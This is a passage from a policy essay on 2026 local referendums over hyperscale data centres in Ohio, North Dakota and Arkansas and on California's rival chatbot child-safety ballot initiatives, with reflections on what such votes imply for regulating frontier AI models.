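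Before the vote, the city offered benefits aimed more directly at residents. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) lists a year without the city's general-fund property tax, 30% off YMCA membership and millions of dollars for the schools. The residents' lawyers say the council's legislation made these benefits depend on a No vote. Trenton Community Alliance, a group funded by Prologis, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and others, canvassed and advertised against the ban.

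Paying people who will live beside a noisy building is reasonable, and a city can hardly share revenue from a project that voters have blocked. But the timing made the offer look like an attempt to buy votes, especially because the council had just tried to prevent the vote. Opponents of AngloGold said it had used similar leverage in Colombia, threatening to withdraw local development money if Cajamarca's council approved a vote.

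About 80% voted for the ban despite the offer. Voters may have thought the sum too small or doubted that they would get it, so the result does not show that offering money never persuades people.

The ban also blocked a second, much larger project, a 1,000-megawatt campus for Amazon on land that Trenton hoped to annex. The trustees of two neighbouring townships had already refused the annexation in August, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026).

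### An unwilling defendant

In a statement in WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*, Prologis said that it respected the process and outcome of the vote, and that the result "does not affect our project". On 9 November lawyers for the residents demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate. On 12 November Prologis sued the city in federal court.

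Prologis makes two requests in its lawsuit that imply different attitudes to the vote. The first is to let Project Mila go ahead under the old rules, which a company could ask for while accepting the ban for everything it builds later. The second, according to WVXU's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*, is to declare the ban unconstitutional. That would cancel the voters' decision for every developer, which is hard to reconcile with respecting the outcome. However, lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so the second request may be a poor guide to what Prologis would settle for.

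For the Amazon campus, the ban works like the Austrian vote on Zwentendorf, because the city can comply by not approving anything. Project Mila is closer to Ecuador's Block 43 because it already has its permits, so construction continues unless the city revokes them or a court steps in. In mid-November the city told the residents' lawyers that it was waiting for officials to certify the election result, and that the question was now for the courts to decide. WCPO found machinery still working on the site.

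The residents doubt that the city will defend the ban vigorously, and a week after Prologis sued, they asked the court to let them join the case. According to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*, they argue in their motion that Trenton and Prologis are allies. They point out that the two fought the petition together in the Ohio Supreme Court, and allege that local officials helped the Chamber of Commerce set up the campaign against the ban. In their view, the lawsuit is really a response to the residents' demand, but Prologis has kept them out of the case by suing the city.

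The city denies that it will hold back and promises to defend the lawsuit. Council members have a personal reason to do so, because on the day of the Trenton vote, voters in Piqua and Urbana removed officials who had supported data centres. But the residents have identified a general weakness of citizens' initiatives. People usually start one because their government disagrees with them, and if someone challenges the result, the same government has to defend it. A model-release law passed over a legislature's objections could run into the same problem. Its drafters could reduce the risk by giving the petitioners an explicit right to defend the law in court.

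Local news had reported no ruling on the motion or on the ban by 5 December 2026.

### Whether Prologis has a vested right

The law of vested rights protects people who rely on official permission. Suppose a family gets a permit for a house and has built the walls when the council rezones the street as a park. Most people would think it unfair to make them tear the house down. The family's case is weaker if they have only cleared the brush. Courts therefore have to decide how much approval a builder must have, and how much work or money they must have put in, before they have a right to continue.

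Prologis argues that a developer in Ohio gains the right once it has valid permits and has spent substantial sums in reliance on them. According to the company's timeline, reported by Giella (2026) in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, the city began approving plans in September 2025 and issued the certificate in December, almost seven months before residents filed their petition. The city kept issuing permits while the neighbour's appeal was pending. Prologis says it had spent more than $31 million by June 2026, during the petition drive, and $42.3 million by the time it sued.

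The residents' lawyers respond that the charter ranks above the zoning code, so a certificate issued under the code cannot remain valid if it conflicts with a charter amendment. Nick Owens, one of the lawyers, also disputes Prologis's claim that the project is "substantially constructed". He says that the company has done only site work and that the site has no servers or power. In his view, the Ohio courts have not settled when a project of this size acquires vested rights.

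At least $11 million of the spending came after the petition drive had begun, when Prologis could see that the rules might change. A court might decide that the company spent this money at its own risk. That ruling probably wouldn't matter much, because the first $31 million is a substantial sum by itself.

Another Ohio developer, K-Nova, argues in a separate dispute with a village that a developer's rights become fixed on the day it applies for a permit, according to the Scioto Post. That rule would be even more generous to developers, since Prologis would not need to have spent anything. Stephen Funk, an Ohio zoning lawyer whom WCPO consulted, also thought the law "very clear" that a city can't apply a new charter amendment to an existing project.

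On the reported facts, Prologis seems to have the stronger case for finishing Project Mila. That argument does not help it strike down the whole ban, because nobody can have relied on a permit the city never issued.

If Prologis wins only its narrower request, the ban would still block Amazon's project, which would have drawn 1,000 of the two projects' combined 1,250 megawatts. But residents would get the building that first led them to organise. They might feel much as people in Cumaral did after Colombia's Constitutional Court voided their vote on oil drilling, although in Trenton the voters rather than the judges changed the rules late.

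Officials elsewhere have handled the same problem differently. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission unanimously approved a data centre on the day Prologis sued, because the developers had applied before the city tightened its rules in October. Urbana's council instead paused large data centres a month after the developer Thor Equities had submitted a site plan, and later removed them from the permitted uses of the land. WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026) reports that Thor sued within days of the second change.

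If legislators introduced licences for frontier models, early holders might claim vested rights, as Prologis did. Their claim would be harder to win if the licences expired after a year or stated from the start that the conditions could change.

### After the vote

Blankenship's group stayed together after it won to try to get a certificate revoked and to join a lawsuit. Other Ohio campaigns were in a similar position.

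Voters in Sprigg Township, on the Ohio River, passed zoning rules with 53% of the vote. People there had been trying since the start of 2026 to pause work on an Amazon data centre. On 30 November, at the trustees' first meeting since the vote, people packed the room and asked for a one-year moratorium. WCPO reports that one trustee asked for more time, and that the trustees took no action and left by the back door while people shouted insults. Earlier that day, Amazon's lawyers had written that the company would seek permission to continue under the new rules, and that it had contracts to honour and had already invested heavily.

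In Piqua, voters recalled three city commissioners, each with at least 70% of the vote, slightly more than the 67% who approved the city's ban. Urbana voters recalled their mayor with 73%. The recalls took place on the same day as the votes on data centres, so they can't be an effect of those votes. They show that campaigners had extended a dispute over buildings to the officials who approved them.

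Officials can prolong a campaign by resisting it. In Edgerton, Kansas, residents petitioned in late summer to block large data centres, and the city sued the two women who had organised the petition. Ledonne, a reporter for the Kansas City station KSHB, quotes the city administrator as saying that the city only wanted a judge to decide whether the petition was legislative or administrative, and had to name a defendant. One judge dismissed the city's lawsuit. In a second case, the court ruled that the petition was legislative, so the council had to adopt it or put it to a vote in the spring. The council had already approved the project that started the dispute, so Edgerton may also face a dispute over vested rights.

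Conserve Ohio, a statewide coalition of lawyers and residents that Owens helped to found, gained the most from the November vote. All ten charter campaigns it had assisted succeeded, and it now wants to use the same method in more towns. It is also collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts. The campaign needed 413,487 signatures by July to reach the 2026 ballot, but in June it postponed the attempt to 2027, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

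The industry has organised too. Soon after the election, Infrastructure for America, an advocacy group whose members include the data-centre companies Compass, Digital Realty, QTS and Vantage, published a "Good Actor Pledge". WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* describes the pledge's seven commitments, which include being open about projects, paying the full cost of power, using less water and creating local jobs. OpenAI made similar promises on 5 November. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, hopes to persuade communities to lift their bans and wants the state to set common rules.

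Voters in the village of Perry had already chosen a stricter version of such a pledge. An ordinance that 87% of them approved requires developers who want tax incentives to first post a bond backing their promises about jobs and tax revenue. A developer that breaks those promises could lose money, rather than just the goodwill it would lose by breaking a voluntary pledge.

The evidence so far seems to fit the organising view better than the outlet view, but it is too early to say. Only a month had passed by early December, and the outlet view allows for a busy few weeks while people finish what they started. News coverage also makes organising look more common than it is, because reporters have nothing to write about in a town where opponents won and went home. The best test will be places such as Granville, where 82% voted for a full ban. If no project was under way there, the campaigners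 have no certificate to fight over. The case for the organising view would then be much stronger if they campaigned in the next town or gathered signatures for the state amendment.

### Bills, water, secrecy and AI

WVXU's reporters found that the cost of electricity was the main complaint in Ohio. People were already struggling with their bills and feared that data centres would raise them. Others mentioned noise, pollution, water and farmland. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed nationally in August opposed data centres in their own communities. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% the cost of utilities.

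The survey and the Ohio interviews differ on how much bills matter. Most people in a national sample have no project nearby and may name the objection they have heard most often, whereas Ohioans had just been through a campaign in which bills were a central issue. Neither source gives a reliable ranking of objections in Trenton.

A city ban is a poor remedy for high electricity bills. Trenton's mayor, Ryan Perry, told the council in November 2025 that the energy company would spread the cost over all its customers, and that bills would rise by 12% even if the data centre went to northern Kentucky. He had an interest in saying so, but his point about shared costs is sound. A city can keep noise and heavy water use away from its residents, but their electricity bills depend on what the whole region builds, which is an argument for a state or regional decision.

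Secrecy made the other complaints worse. WVXU's *Data center in Trenton spurs transparency concerns* (2026) reports that residents were uneasy about how the project had come about. Lorie Blankenship, who runs WATER, accused officials of hiding it and of ignoring questions about noise, water and air pollution. Prologis replied that its staff had spent months answering residents' questions. Both accounts could be true if Prologis began answering only after the land deal and the zoning change, when residents had much less chance to influence the outcome.

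There is some evidence that voters had AI itself in mind. According to the Marietta Times (2026), Barry Blankenship justified the ban partly on the grounds that hyperscale sites are used to train and run AI models, and he cited pollution from a data centre in Tennessee belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. The exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people's views of data centres were correlated with their views of AI. In an NBC exit poll that Engadget cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

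Distrust of AI may lead people to oppose data centres, but expecting a noisy data centre next door may instead lead them to dislike the AI industry. The NBC question also combined AI and data centres, so it is unclear which one respondents meant. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warned that concern about data centres is linked to household costs and local taxes, and that it would be a mistake to attribute candidates' defeats directly to that concern.

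The bans apply to data centres regardless of what they are used for. Trenton's would cover a 30-megawatt site that stores family photographs but not a 20-megawatt site that runs chatbots. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition pointed out that not every data centre is built to support AI. WVXU reports that cloud computing accounts for most of the work in operating data centres, although AI is the main reason companies are building new ones.

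The margins exaggerate opposition across the state. Ohio's measures passed or failed by 53% to 87%, mostly in places where opponents were strong enough to force a vote. In Ohio Northern's statewide poll in October, 55% opposed data centres in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and limits on power. Both figures are lower because polls include people who are unsure, but Ohioans overall seem less hostile than the people of Trenton. A temporary halt is more popular, with 71% support in a Bowling Green State University poll.

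The November results are strong evidence that many communities don't want a hyperscale data centre nearby, but much weaker evidence of their views on AI. None of the 41 measures was about whether a company should release a model or what safeguards the model should have. Someone could vote for Trenton's ban and still use a chatbot without contradiction. If a state held a vote on frontier models, people worried about noise and water would have no particular reason to take the same side, so campaigners would have to find much of their majority among other groups.

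## Harwood and Clarksville: voting on projects whose owners and users are hard to identify

Opponents of data centres lost three local votes in 2026, one in Harwood, North Dakota, and two in Clarksville, Arkansas. In both towns the developer builds data centres for other companies to use, and many residents learned of the project only when construction was about to start or had begun. Trenton's residents also found out late but voted against the developer by four to one, so late discovery alone cannot explain the results in Harwood and Clarksville.

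### Harwood: 21 days from announcement to construction

Harwood has about 940 people and lies ten miles from Fargo. In July 2025 the mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with Applied Digital, a Texas company that wanted to build a $3 billion data centre in the area. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, cites the local newspaper for this.

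Residents heard about the plan in August. More than 100 people came to the first public meeting on 25 August, where Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, said the council had not yet voted on anything, according to McDonald's *Proposed Harwood data center presentation draws opposition* (2025). North Dakota Monitor's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025) reports that the council gave its first approval in early September. The council then voted unanimously to rezone the farmland at a packed special meeting. MinotVoice's *Despite calls to postpone decision, Harwood greenlights $3 billion AI center* reports that some residents were already wondering about a recall.

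Applied Digital broke ground the same month. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the opposition, says construction started 21 days after the announcement. Nick Phillips of Applied Digital told Rogelberg that the company holds far more public meetings than the law requires. That may be true, but three weeks is very little time to learn what a 280-megawatt data centre is, let alone organise against one.

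When the council approved the building, residents did not know who would use it. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026) reports that Applied Digital announced a 15-year lease in October 2025, worth about $5 billion, with a large cloud company that it did not name. By the November 2026 election, Bloomberg's Thornton and Ford could name Oracle as the eventual customer. But Oracle rents computing power to other companies, so residents cannot tell from its name which AI models the building will run.

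### What Harwood voted on

Swartz's group, Voices of Harwood, drafted an amendment to the town's charter. In August 2026 it collected 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the 40 it needed. Greenwood (2026) explains in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would have required large projects to have an independent professional review, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence. Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, drawing on Business Insider, adds that the amendment had a size threshold that a new petrol station would not have met.

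The amendment would not have stopped the building Applied Digital was already putting up. But MeteoWeb's *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post, reports that the reviews would also have covered changes and extensions to existing facilities. The site could grow from 160 acres to 900, so the amendment might well have applied to the company's next phase.

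On 3 November the measure lost by 325 votes to 105. The Yes side got only 14 more votes than it had signatures, so the campaign seems to have persuaded hardly anyone who had not already signed.

Swartz blames his three-to-one defeat on official opposition and the wording of the ballot. He told Fortune that the text differed significantly from what his group had submitted, and told Bloomberg that with the town's description, "even I would've voted no". He has an obvious reason to blame the wording, but he has identified a weakness of citizens' initiatives. A town government that opposes a petition may write the description that voters read.

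The result is weaker evidence of opinion on data centres than the headlines suggested. Hankey himself said the vote was not a referendum on them, since the amendment also covered other businesses and would have been expensive for a small city. Mark Kerkvliet, who has lived in Harwood for forty years, came to support the project after checking with the local electricity cooperative that the data centre would not raise bills. In Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*, he says he likes neither data centres nor AI but thinks this one is good for the town.

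### Clarksville: $50 billion in bonds for an unidentified company

In 2022, Serverfarm, a California developer, began quietly preparing a $6.6 billion data centre in Clarksville, a town of just under 10,000 people. The project won zoning and council approvals without much controversy, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026). In January 2026, two years after hearing a friend mention the project, Karen Fawley looked out of her mother's hospital window and saw the wooded hillside next door coming down.

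In July about 100 people attended a town hall that residents organised, and sent in more than 80 questions. Only two of the six council members came, and they could not answer many of the questions. The mayor held his own meeting at the same time. Aaron Pilkington, a state representative who supports the project, responded to complaints of secrecy by saying he didn't know what people had wanted officials to do, short of running television adverts. He has a point, because the city did hold public meetings about the approvals, but public notices are of little use to people who don't know to look for them.

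On 30 July the council unanimously approved two ordinances (Swaim, 2026, *Clarksville City Council approves $55 billion in bonds for data center*). One allowed up to $50 billion in bonds for equipment that Hatchbo LLC would lease. The other allowed up to $5 billion for land and buildings that SF ARK1 LLC, a Serverfarm company, would lease. Opponents gathered 425 signatures against each ordinance, which forced a vote on both.

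The bonds are large for a small town, but Clarksville would not have to repay them. The city issues them and leases the property to the companies, which are responsible for the debt. The public does lose tax revenue, because the ordinances also cut the property tax by 65% for 30 years. McCauley notes that the vote was not directly about whether Serverfarm could build. Debra Hobbs, a former state legislator who helped get the ordinances on the ballot, thought the city was giving away too much and hoped it would renegotiate.

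About 1,006 people voted on 1 December, and around 65% of them approved the bonds. The roughly 350 No votes were fewer than the signatures on each petition. Some signers may have wanted only a vote, and others probably stayed at home. Pilkington told the Arkansas Advocate that some residents had changed their minds after talking to neighbours, officials and Serverfarm.

Hobbs thought that Serverfarm's local spending had helped win people over. In the months before the vote, the company gave $150,000 to the school district and opened an office in town. The gift is small for a $6.6 billion project, but a donation to schools is easier to notice than taxes a company will not pay over the next 30 years.

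Neither losing side has tried to overturn the result. Hobbs does not think anyone can stop the project now and wants to get more people involved in local issues. Swartz said of a second attempt, "I don’t know how much more in the tank I have." He had paid for much of the campaign himself and thought the ballot wording was unfair, so he seems to have given up more from exhaustion than from losers' consent.

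### Who is behind a deployment

In the Clarksville ballot, residents knew Hatchbo's name but not its owner, even though Hatchbo could receive ten times as much bond financing as Serverfarm's company. The online petition *Stop the Mega Data Center in Clarksville, Arkansas* complained that Serverfarm had not named its end customer. Solaris Power Solutions blacked out even Hatchbo's postal address in the public version of its *Master Equipment Rental Agreement* (2026) with Hatchbo, saying that publishing such details would cause it competitive harm.

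Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* gives two clues linking Hatchbo to Meta. A securities filing describes Hatchbo as an affiliate of a global technology company that works in AI, and a manager at a Delaware firm that sets up companies appears in the records of Hatchbo and four confirmed Meta front companies. The second clue is weak because the same manager is an officer of 78 companies. Nobody has confirmed that Meta is involved.

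Hunterbrook had better evidence in Piqua, Ohio, where the city had signed an NDA with a developer called J5 LLC. A corporate filing lists J5's address as a building at Meta's headquarters. The city commission had approved the project by emergency resolution while residents did not know who was behind it.

Such arrangements are common:

- In Wisconsin, a state agency signed an NDA with a shell company, Balloonist LLC, 19 months before Beaver Dam residents heard about a data centre there, and 23 months before Menomonie residents heard about another. These gaps come from Wisconsin Watch's *Use of NDAs for Wisconsin data centers wider than previously known* (2026). The Beaver Dam project turned out to be Meta's.
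- In Mason County, Kentucky, officials approved a 2.2-gigawatt project in October 2026 after about two years of work. NDAs hid Meta's name until that week, according to WVXU's *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky* (2026).
- In West Memphis, Arkansas, officials would only say that Groot LLC was a large American company. WREG's *Fortune 100 company working to build data center in West Memphis* cites a business newspaper that identified it as Google.
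- In Palm Coast, Florida, a small data centre had the code names "Project Orchid" and "Parakeet Gumbo". FlaglerLive's *Records Reveal Some Details as Construction Starts On Scaled Down Data Center* explains that state law lets companies keep some projects confidential for one to two years.

When voters don't know who will use a data center, they judge the company they can see. In Clarksville that was Serverfarm, with its new office and its gift to the schools. The user's identity matters little for noise, since the cooling fans are equally loud whoever owns the servers, but it matters more for promises that depend on the user staying for decades. Some Harwood residents were thinking of Janesville, Wisconsin, where a car factory closed and left expensive pollution behind. To judge that risk, people need to know who the user is and how secure its business looks.

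Bargaining is also harder when residents don't know who will use the site. In Clifton Township, Pennsylvania, the township and a developer called 1778 Rich Pike LLC drafted a settlement over the zoning for a large data center campus, but the supervisors rejected it by two votes to one. WVIA News' *Settlement with data center developer over zoning rejected in Lackawanna County township* (2025) reports that the developer had its own NDA with the company that would run the site. Such a developer can promise trees and a lower roof, but it cannot safely promise how much water or power the operator will use unless the operator has agreed, and residents cannot ask the operator themselves if they don't know who it is.

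Learning the user's name does not fully solve this problem. Mason County knows it is dealing with Meta, but its agreement is with a subsidiary, Chrisham LLC. A subsidiary's contract generally does not bind the parent company unless the parent guarantees it.

### Whether the public knows the AI companies

The maker of a frontier model is usually easier to identify than the user of a data centre. Computer Weekly put the leading chatbots at roughly 1.5 billion monthly active users in early 2026, so many people know at least one product. But someone can use ChatGPT every day without knowing that OpenAI makes it, who runs OpenAI or which investors it answers to. A survey of this knowledge would have to ask people to name the companies and their leaders unprompted, because people can guess from a list of names.

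Voters may also use their opinion of a familiar chatbot to judge other uses of the same model. Suppose a state voted on whether to license a model that runs both a popular chatbot and software for screening job applicants. Most voters would have used the chatbot, but few would know which employers used the screening software.

An AI company has more control over a model than a property developer has over its tenant. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can impose conditions on business customers and cut off those that break them. Bargaining with the company therefore makes sense even when its customers are unknown.

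Karr (2026), writing for the advocacy group Free Press in *Watching Wisconsin’s Secretive Data Centers*, says that leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, routinely require officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) for data center projects. The Wisconsin records partly support him. They include NDAs for the OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage project in Port Washington, but the state agency signed those six months after the city had announced the project, so they could hide its details but not its existence.

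### Who pays for a campaign

In Harwood, the area's chamber of commerce campaigned openly against the amendment. Swartz said the chamber sent a mailer for every one Voices of Harwood sent. Voters knew the chamber's name but may not have known which members wanted the amendment to fail or whether any of them had paid for the mailers.

Knowing who paid for a claim is most useful when voters cannot check it themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, the chamber's materials said the amendment would cost taxpayers $300,000 to $544,000. Blueconomy reports that the data centre should bring Harwood about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times its 2024 total, which implies that the town collected about $275,000 that year. Even the chamber's lower figure exceeds a year of property tax at that level, so voters had good reason to ask where the estimate came from and who had paid for it.

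A campaign group's name can hide who funds it. The Trenton Community Alliance sounds like a residents' association, but its funders included Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. Pilkington, who advised voters as an elected official, has also founded a group that promotes investment in data centres and AI.

Similar groups work on AI policy itself. Computer Weekly reports that Meta led the launch of a California super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to oppose lawmakers who want to regulate AI. The magazine calls this dark money, but the term is a little loose here because super PACs generally have to disclose their donors. The original source can still be hard to trace if a donor is an organisation that keeps its own funders secret.

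Hidden funding makes it harder for voters to judge how far to trust a message. They may mistake an industry campaign for their neighbours' opinion, or suspect that industry is funding neighbours who sincerely support a project. Disclosure would help those supporters as well as opponents.

### People who are affected but unorganised

Some people affected by a project have neither a vote on it nor an organisation to speak for them. In August 2025 Hankey complained that the nastiest objections came from people in Fargo and neighbouring Moorhead. Some of them lived close enough to have a stake in the project, but none of them could vote on the amendment a year later.

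Residents of a mobile home park in Mason County will probably have to move to make way for Meta. One of them, Lisa Helphanstine, told WVXU she had no idea what she would do. The residents can easily find one another, and reporters can find them. The workers who label AI training data are much more scattered. Many work from home through online platforms or for contractors in low-wage countries. In February 2025, 339 Kenyan workers founded the Data Labelers Association, whose president complained to Computer Weekly of low pay and a lack of recognition. An American town's vote on a data centre gives these workers no say, even if they helped train the models that will run there.

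People whose jobs AI will change are even harder to organise, because many of them don't yet know that they will be affected. A bookkeeper whose employer will buy an AI system next year has no particular reason to attend a zoning meeting this year.

A referendum can help unorganised people if they belong to the electorate. A tenant who has never joined a campaign gets the same vote as the head of the chamber of commerce, whereas a public consultation mostly gathers the views of people who know about it and have time to reply. But a referendum does not help people outside the electorate, and most of the people affected by a frontier model would usually be outside it.

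### The case for confidentiality

Developers and officials have some respectable reasons for secrecy. A company buying land from dozens of owners will pay more once they learn the buyer is Meta. It may also not want rivals to know where it is expanding. Places compete for projects too, and Wisconsin's development agency argues that NDAs let companies share information while still comparing sites. In Cassville, Wisconsin, a county development official refused to name a company to avoid jeopardising its project, according to Route Fifty's *In rural Wisconsin, a town pushes aside a plan* (2026).

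Hankey told Business Insider that he did not regret signing the NDA. Without it, he said, the data centre would almost certainly be in Fargo and Harwood would get no tax from it.

But Fargo already knew about the project. Its mayor had signed an NDA too, and *Documents*, a newsletter post by watchingnd that is sympathetic to the developer, reproduces records of Fargo's talks with Applied Digital that summer. Fargo had planned to annex the land. The NDAs therefore kept the plan from residents of both cities but not from the rival government. Perhaps Applied Digital would only talk to officials who signed, in which case Hankey was right that he had to sign. But the company's insistence on secrecy would not show that the project needed it.

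Port Washington is evidence that a city can refuse to sign an NDA. Its mayor boasted that it had not signed one, and it still got a $15 billion data-centre campus. But Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin Communities Face Scrutiny Over Data Center Secrecy* (2026) reports that on the day he said so, the city was in court for withholding documents about the project. A Wisconsin legislator plans to introduce a ban on data-centre NDAs in January 2027. Port Washington's case suggests that stronger public-records rules would also be needed.

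The reasons for secrecy also weaken with time. Secrecy is no longer needed to protect land prices once the owners have agreed to sell, or because of competition between towns once the company has chosen one. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Microsoft's NDA came only two months before the village announced the project, which makes Menomonie's 23 months of secrecy hard to justify.

It is less clear whether openness would help developers win approval. Heatmap's *Secrecy Is Backfiring on Data Center Developers* argues that secrecy makes people distrust a company's energy and water figures and lets activists fill the gap. In Cassville, a town supervisor said he didn't know what to think because there was no information, and the town set the plan aside. But a developer in Nobles County, Minnesota, told News From The States that transparency is slower and gives a better outcome, then lost his rezoning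 by three votes to two. In DeForest, Wisconsin, a developer that had used an NDA later dropped its project. These cases are too few to show which approach wins more approvals.

Secrecy gives a developer time. In Harwood, the company was building within weeks of the announcement, and opponents did not get a vote until more than a year later. By then, no measure they could realistically pass would have affected the project. A developer that expects opposition therefore has a strong reason to stay quiet, even if doing so damages trust.

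### Why these two towns voted differently

Secrecy about who would use a project does not explain the results. Voters in both Harwood and Clarksville sided with the developer, although Oracle's name was public before the Harwood vote and the Clarksville bonds were for a company nobody had identified. In Piqua, where the city had concealed the name of the company behind the project, voters approved a ban and recalled three commissioners.

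Official advice does not explain the results either. The mayor of Harwood and the council in Clarksville supported the developers, but so did the councils in Trenton and Piqua. Campaign money does not explain them, since Trenton's voters rejected a well-funded campaign and a generous offer from the city.

The amount of money a town expects to receive is a more promising explanation. Harwood's $1.65 million a year is about $1,750 per resident. Trenton's city government would have received about $34 per resident while the tax break lasted, although the schools would have received more. Applied Digital had also helped fund Harwood's fire service and a winter shelter for homeless people. In Clarksville, where two factories had closed, people worried about the young leaving for lack of good jobs, and Serverfarm's supporters promised more than 200 permanent jobs.

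It also mattered that both projects were well under way. Chris Higgins, a Harwood councilman, reasoned that if the project was going to happen anyway, the city should make sure to benefit from it. He warned that the amendment might lead Applied Digital to take its site out of the city, which would then lose the tax revenue. Fawley had felt that nothing could be done in Clarksville once construction began. Trenton's residents, by contrast, voted when Project Mila was only at the site-work stage, and their ban could also block a second project that had not started.

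The ballot questions differed too. Harwood's amendment offered extra procedure but no power to stop the existing building, and a No vote in Clarksville would have put a tax deal at risk without directly forbidding construction, whereas Trenton's voters could choose a ban. With two towns and this many differences, nobody can say how much each difference contributed, but the stage of the projects and the revenue at stake fit the results better than visibility or official advice.

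Secrecy may still have mattered indirectly by delaying opposition until the buildings were under construction. The long wait for a vote on Yasuní similarly gave Ecuador's government time to start pumping oil.

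## California's chatbot ballot initiatives: the threat of a vote as a bargaining tool

In late 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed rival ballot initiatives in California on how chatbots may treat children. They merged the two in January 2026 and dropped the merged measure a month later. In September the governor signed a law on the same subject, so the dispute led to new rules without a vote.

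### A veto and two rival initiatives

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. The law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. The same month, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to the California Legislature's analysis, AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations with them.

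Common Sense Media had co-sponsored the vetoed bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the law that Newsom did sign "basically a Nothing Burger" (The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*).

Later that month, Steyer's group filed an initiative that went further than the vetoed bill. According to the official summary, the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products. Prohibits Smartphones in Schools* (2025), it would have banned giving children AI products that present an "unacceptable risk", including some companion chatbots. It would also have required companies to assess and label the risks of their products, and allowed families to seek new monetary penalties in court.

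On 5 December Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer, filed a rival initiative for OpenAI. It mostly repeated SB 243, which was already law. OpenAI said in its submission that it filed the initiative because opponents of AI were trying to block that law before it took effect, Wolffe reports in *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*.

Padilla accused OpenAI of trying to make his law harder to strengthen. California's legislature can't freely amend a law that voters have passed.

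The rival measure could also have defeated Steyer's without persuading anyone to vote against it. Each initiative had a clause that would void the other if both passed and the other got fewer Yes votes. If 55% of voters approved Steyer's strict measure and 60% approved the mild rival, because many parents voted for both, only the rival would take effect.

### What each side gave up

The two sides announced a merged measure on 9 January 2026. Hiltachk's law firm, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, had filed it the day before as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, under the title *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026).

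CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* reports that Common Sense Media gave up its proposed ban on chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk with minors, and an unrelated proposal to ban smartphones in schools. It also gave up its proposal to allow new lawsuits, and Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that enforcement by the state attorney general replaced them.

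OpenAI accepted requirements that were not in its first draft. Companies would have to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and pay for an independent audit every year. They could not target advertising at children or sell their data without a parent's consent.

Other child-safety groups thought Common Sense Media had conceded too much. The measure required companies to assess the risk of "severe harm", which it defined as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which has sponsored AI laws in the state, objected that the definition left out mental and emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

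CITED was right about the definition, but a separate clause did address some emotional harm by requiring reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to cut themselves off from family and friends. Critics also complained that the measure limited lawsuits. Families would have kept their right to sue over breaches of SB 243, but only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or up to $10,000 if the violation was wilful.

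### 546,651 signatures or 874,641

News reports disagreed about how many signatures the merged measure needed. California requires signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor to put an ordinary law on the ballot, and 8% for a constitutional amendment. For 2026, those thresholds were 546,651 and 874,641 signatures.

CalMatters (2026) described the measure as a constitutional amendment and gave the higher signature requirement. The official title, in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), calls it an "initiative statute", meaning an ordinary law, so the correct requirement was 546,651 signatures.

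Padilla also wrongly objected that the initiative would freeze chatbot rules into the constitution. But his underlying worry was reasonable, because the merged measure let the legislature amend it only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. John Bennett of CITED feared that lawmakers would be unable to respond to new dangers.

The law that legislators eventually passed got far more than two-thirds of the vote in both houses, so a two-thirds requirement can be met. But on a more closely divided question, a company that wanted to block a change would have needed to win over only about a third of one house instead of half.

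### How a threatened vote changes a negotiation

People decide what to accept in a negotiation based on what they expect to happen if it fails. After Newsom's veto, AI companies could expect to keep the existing mild law, so they had little reason to offer more until a well-funded initiative changed that expectation.

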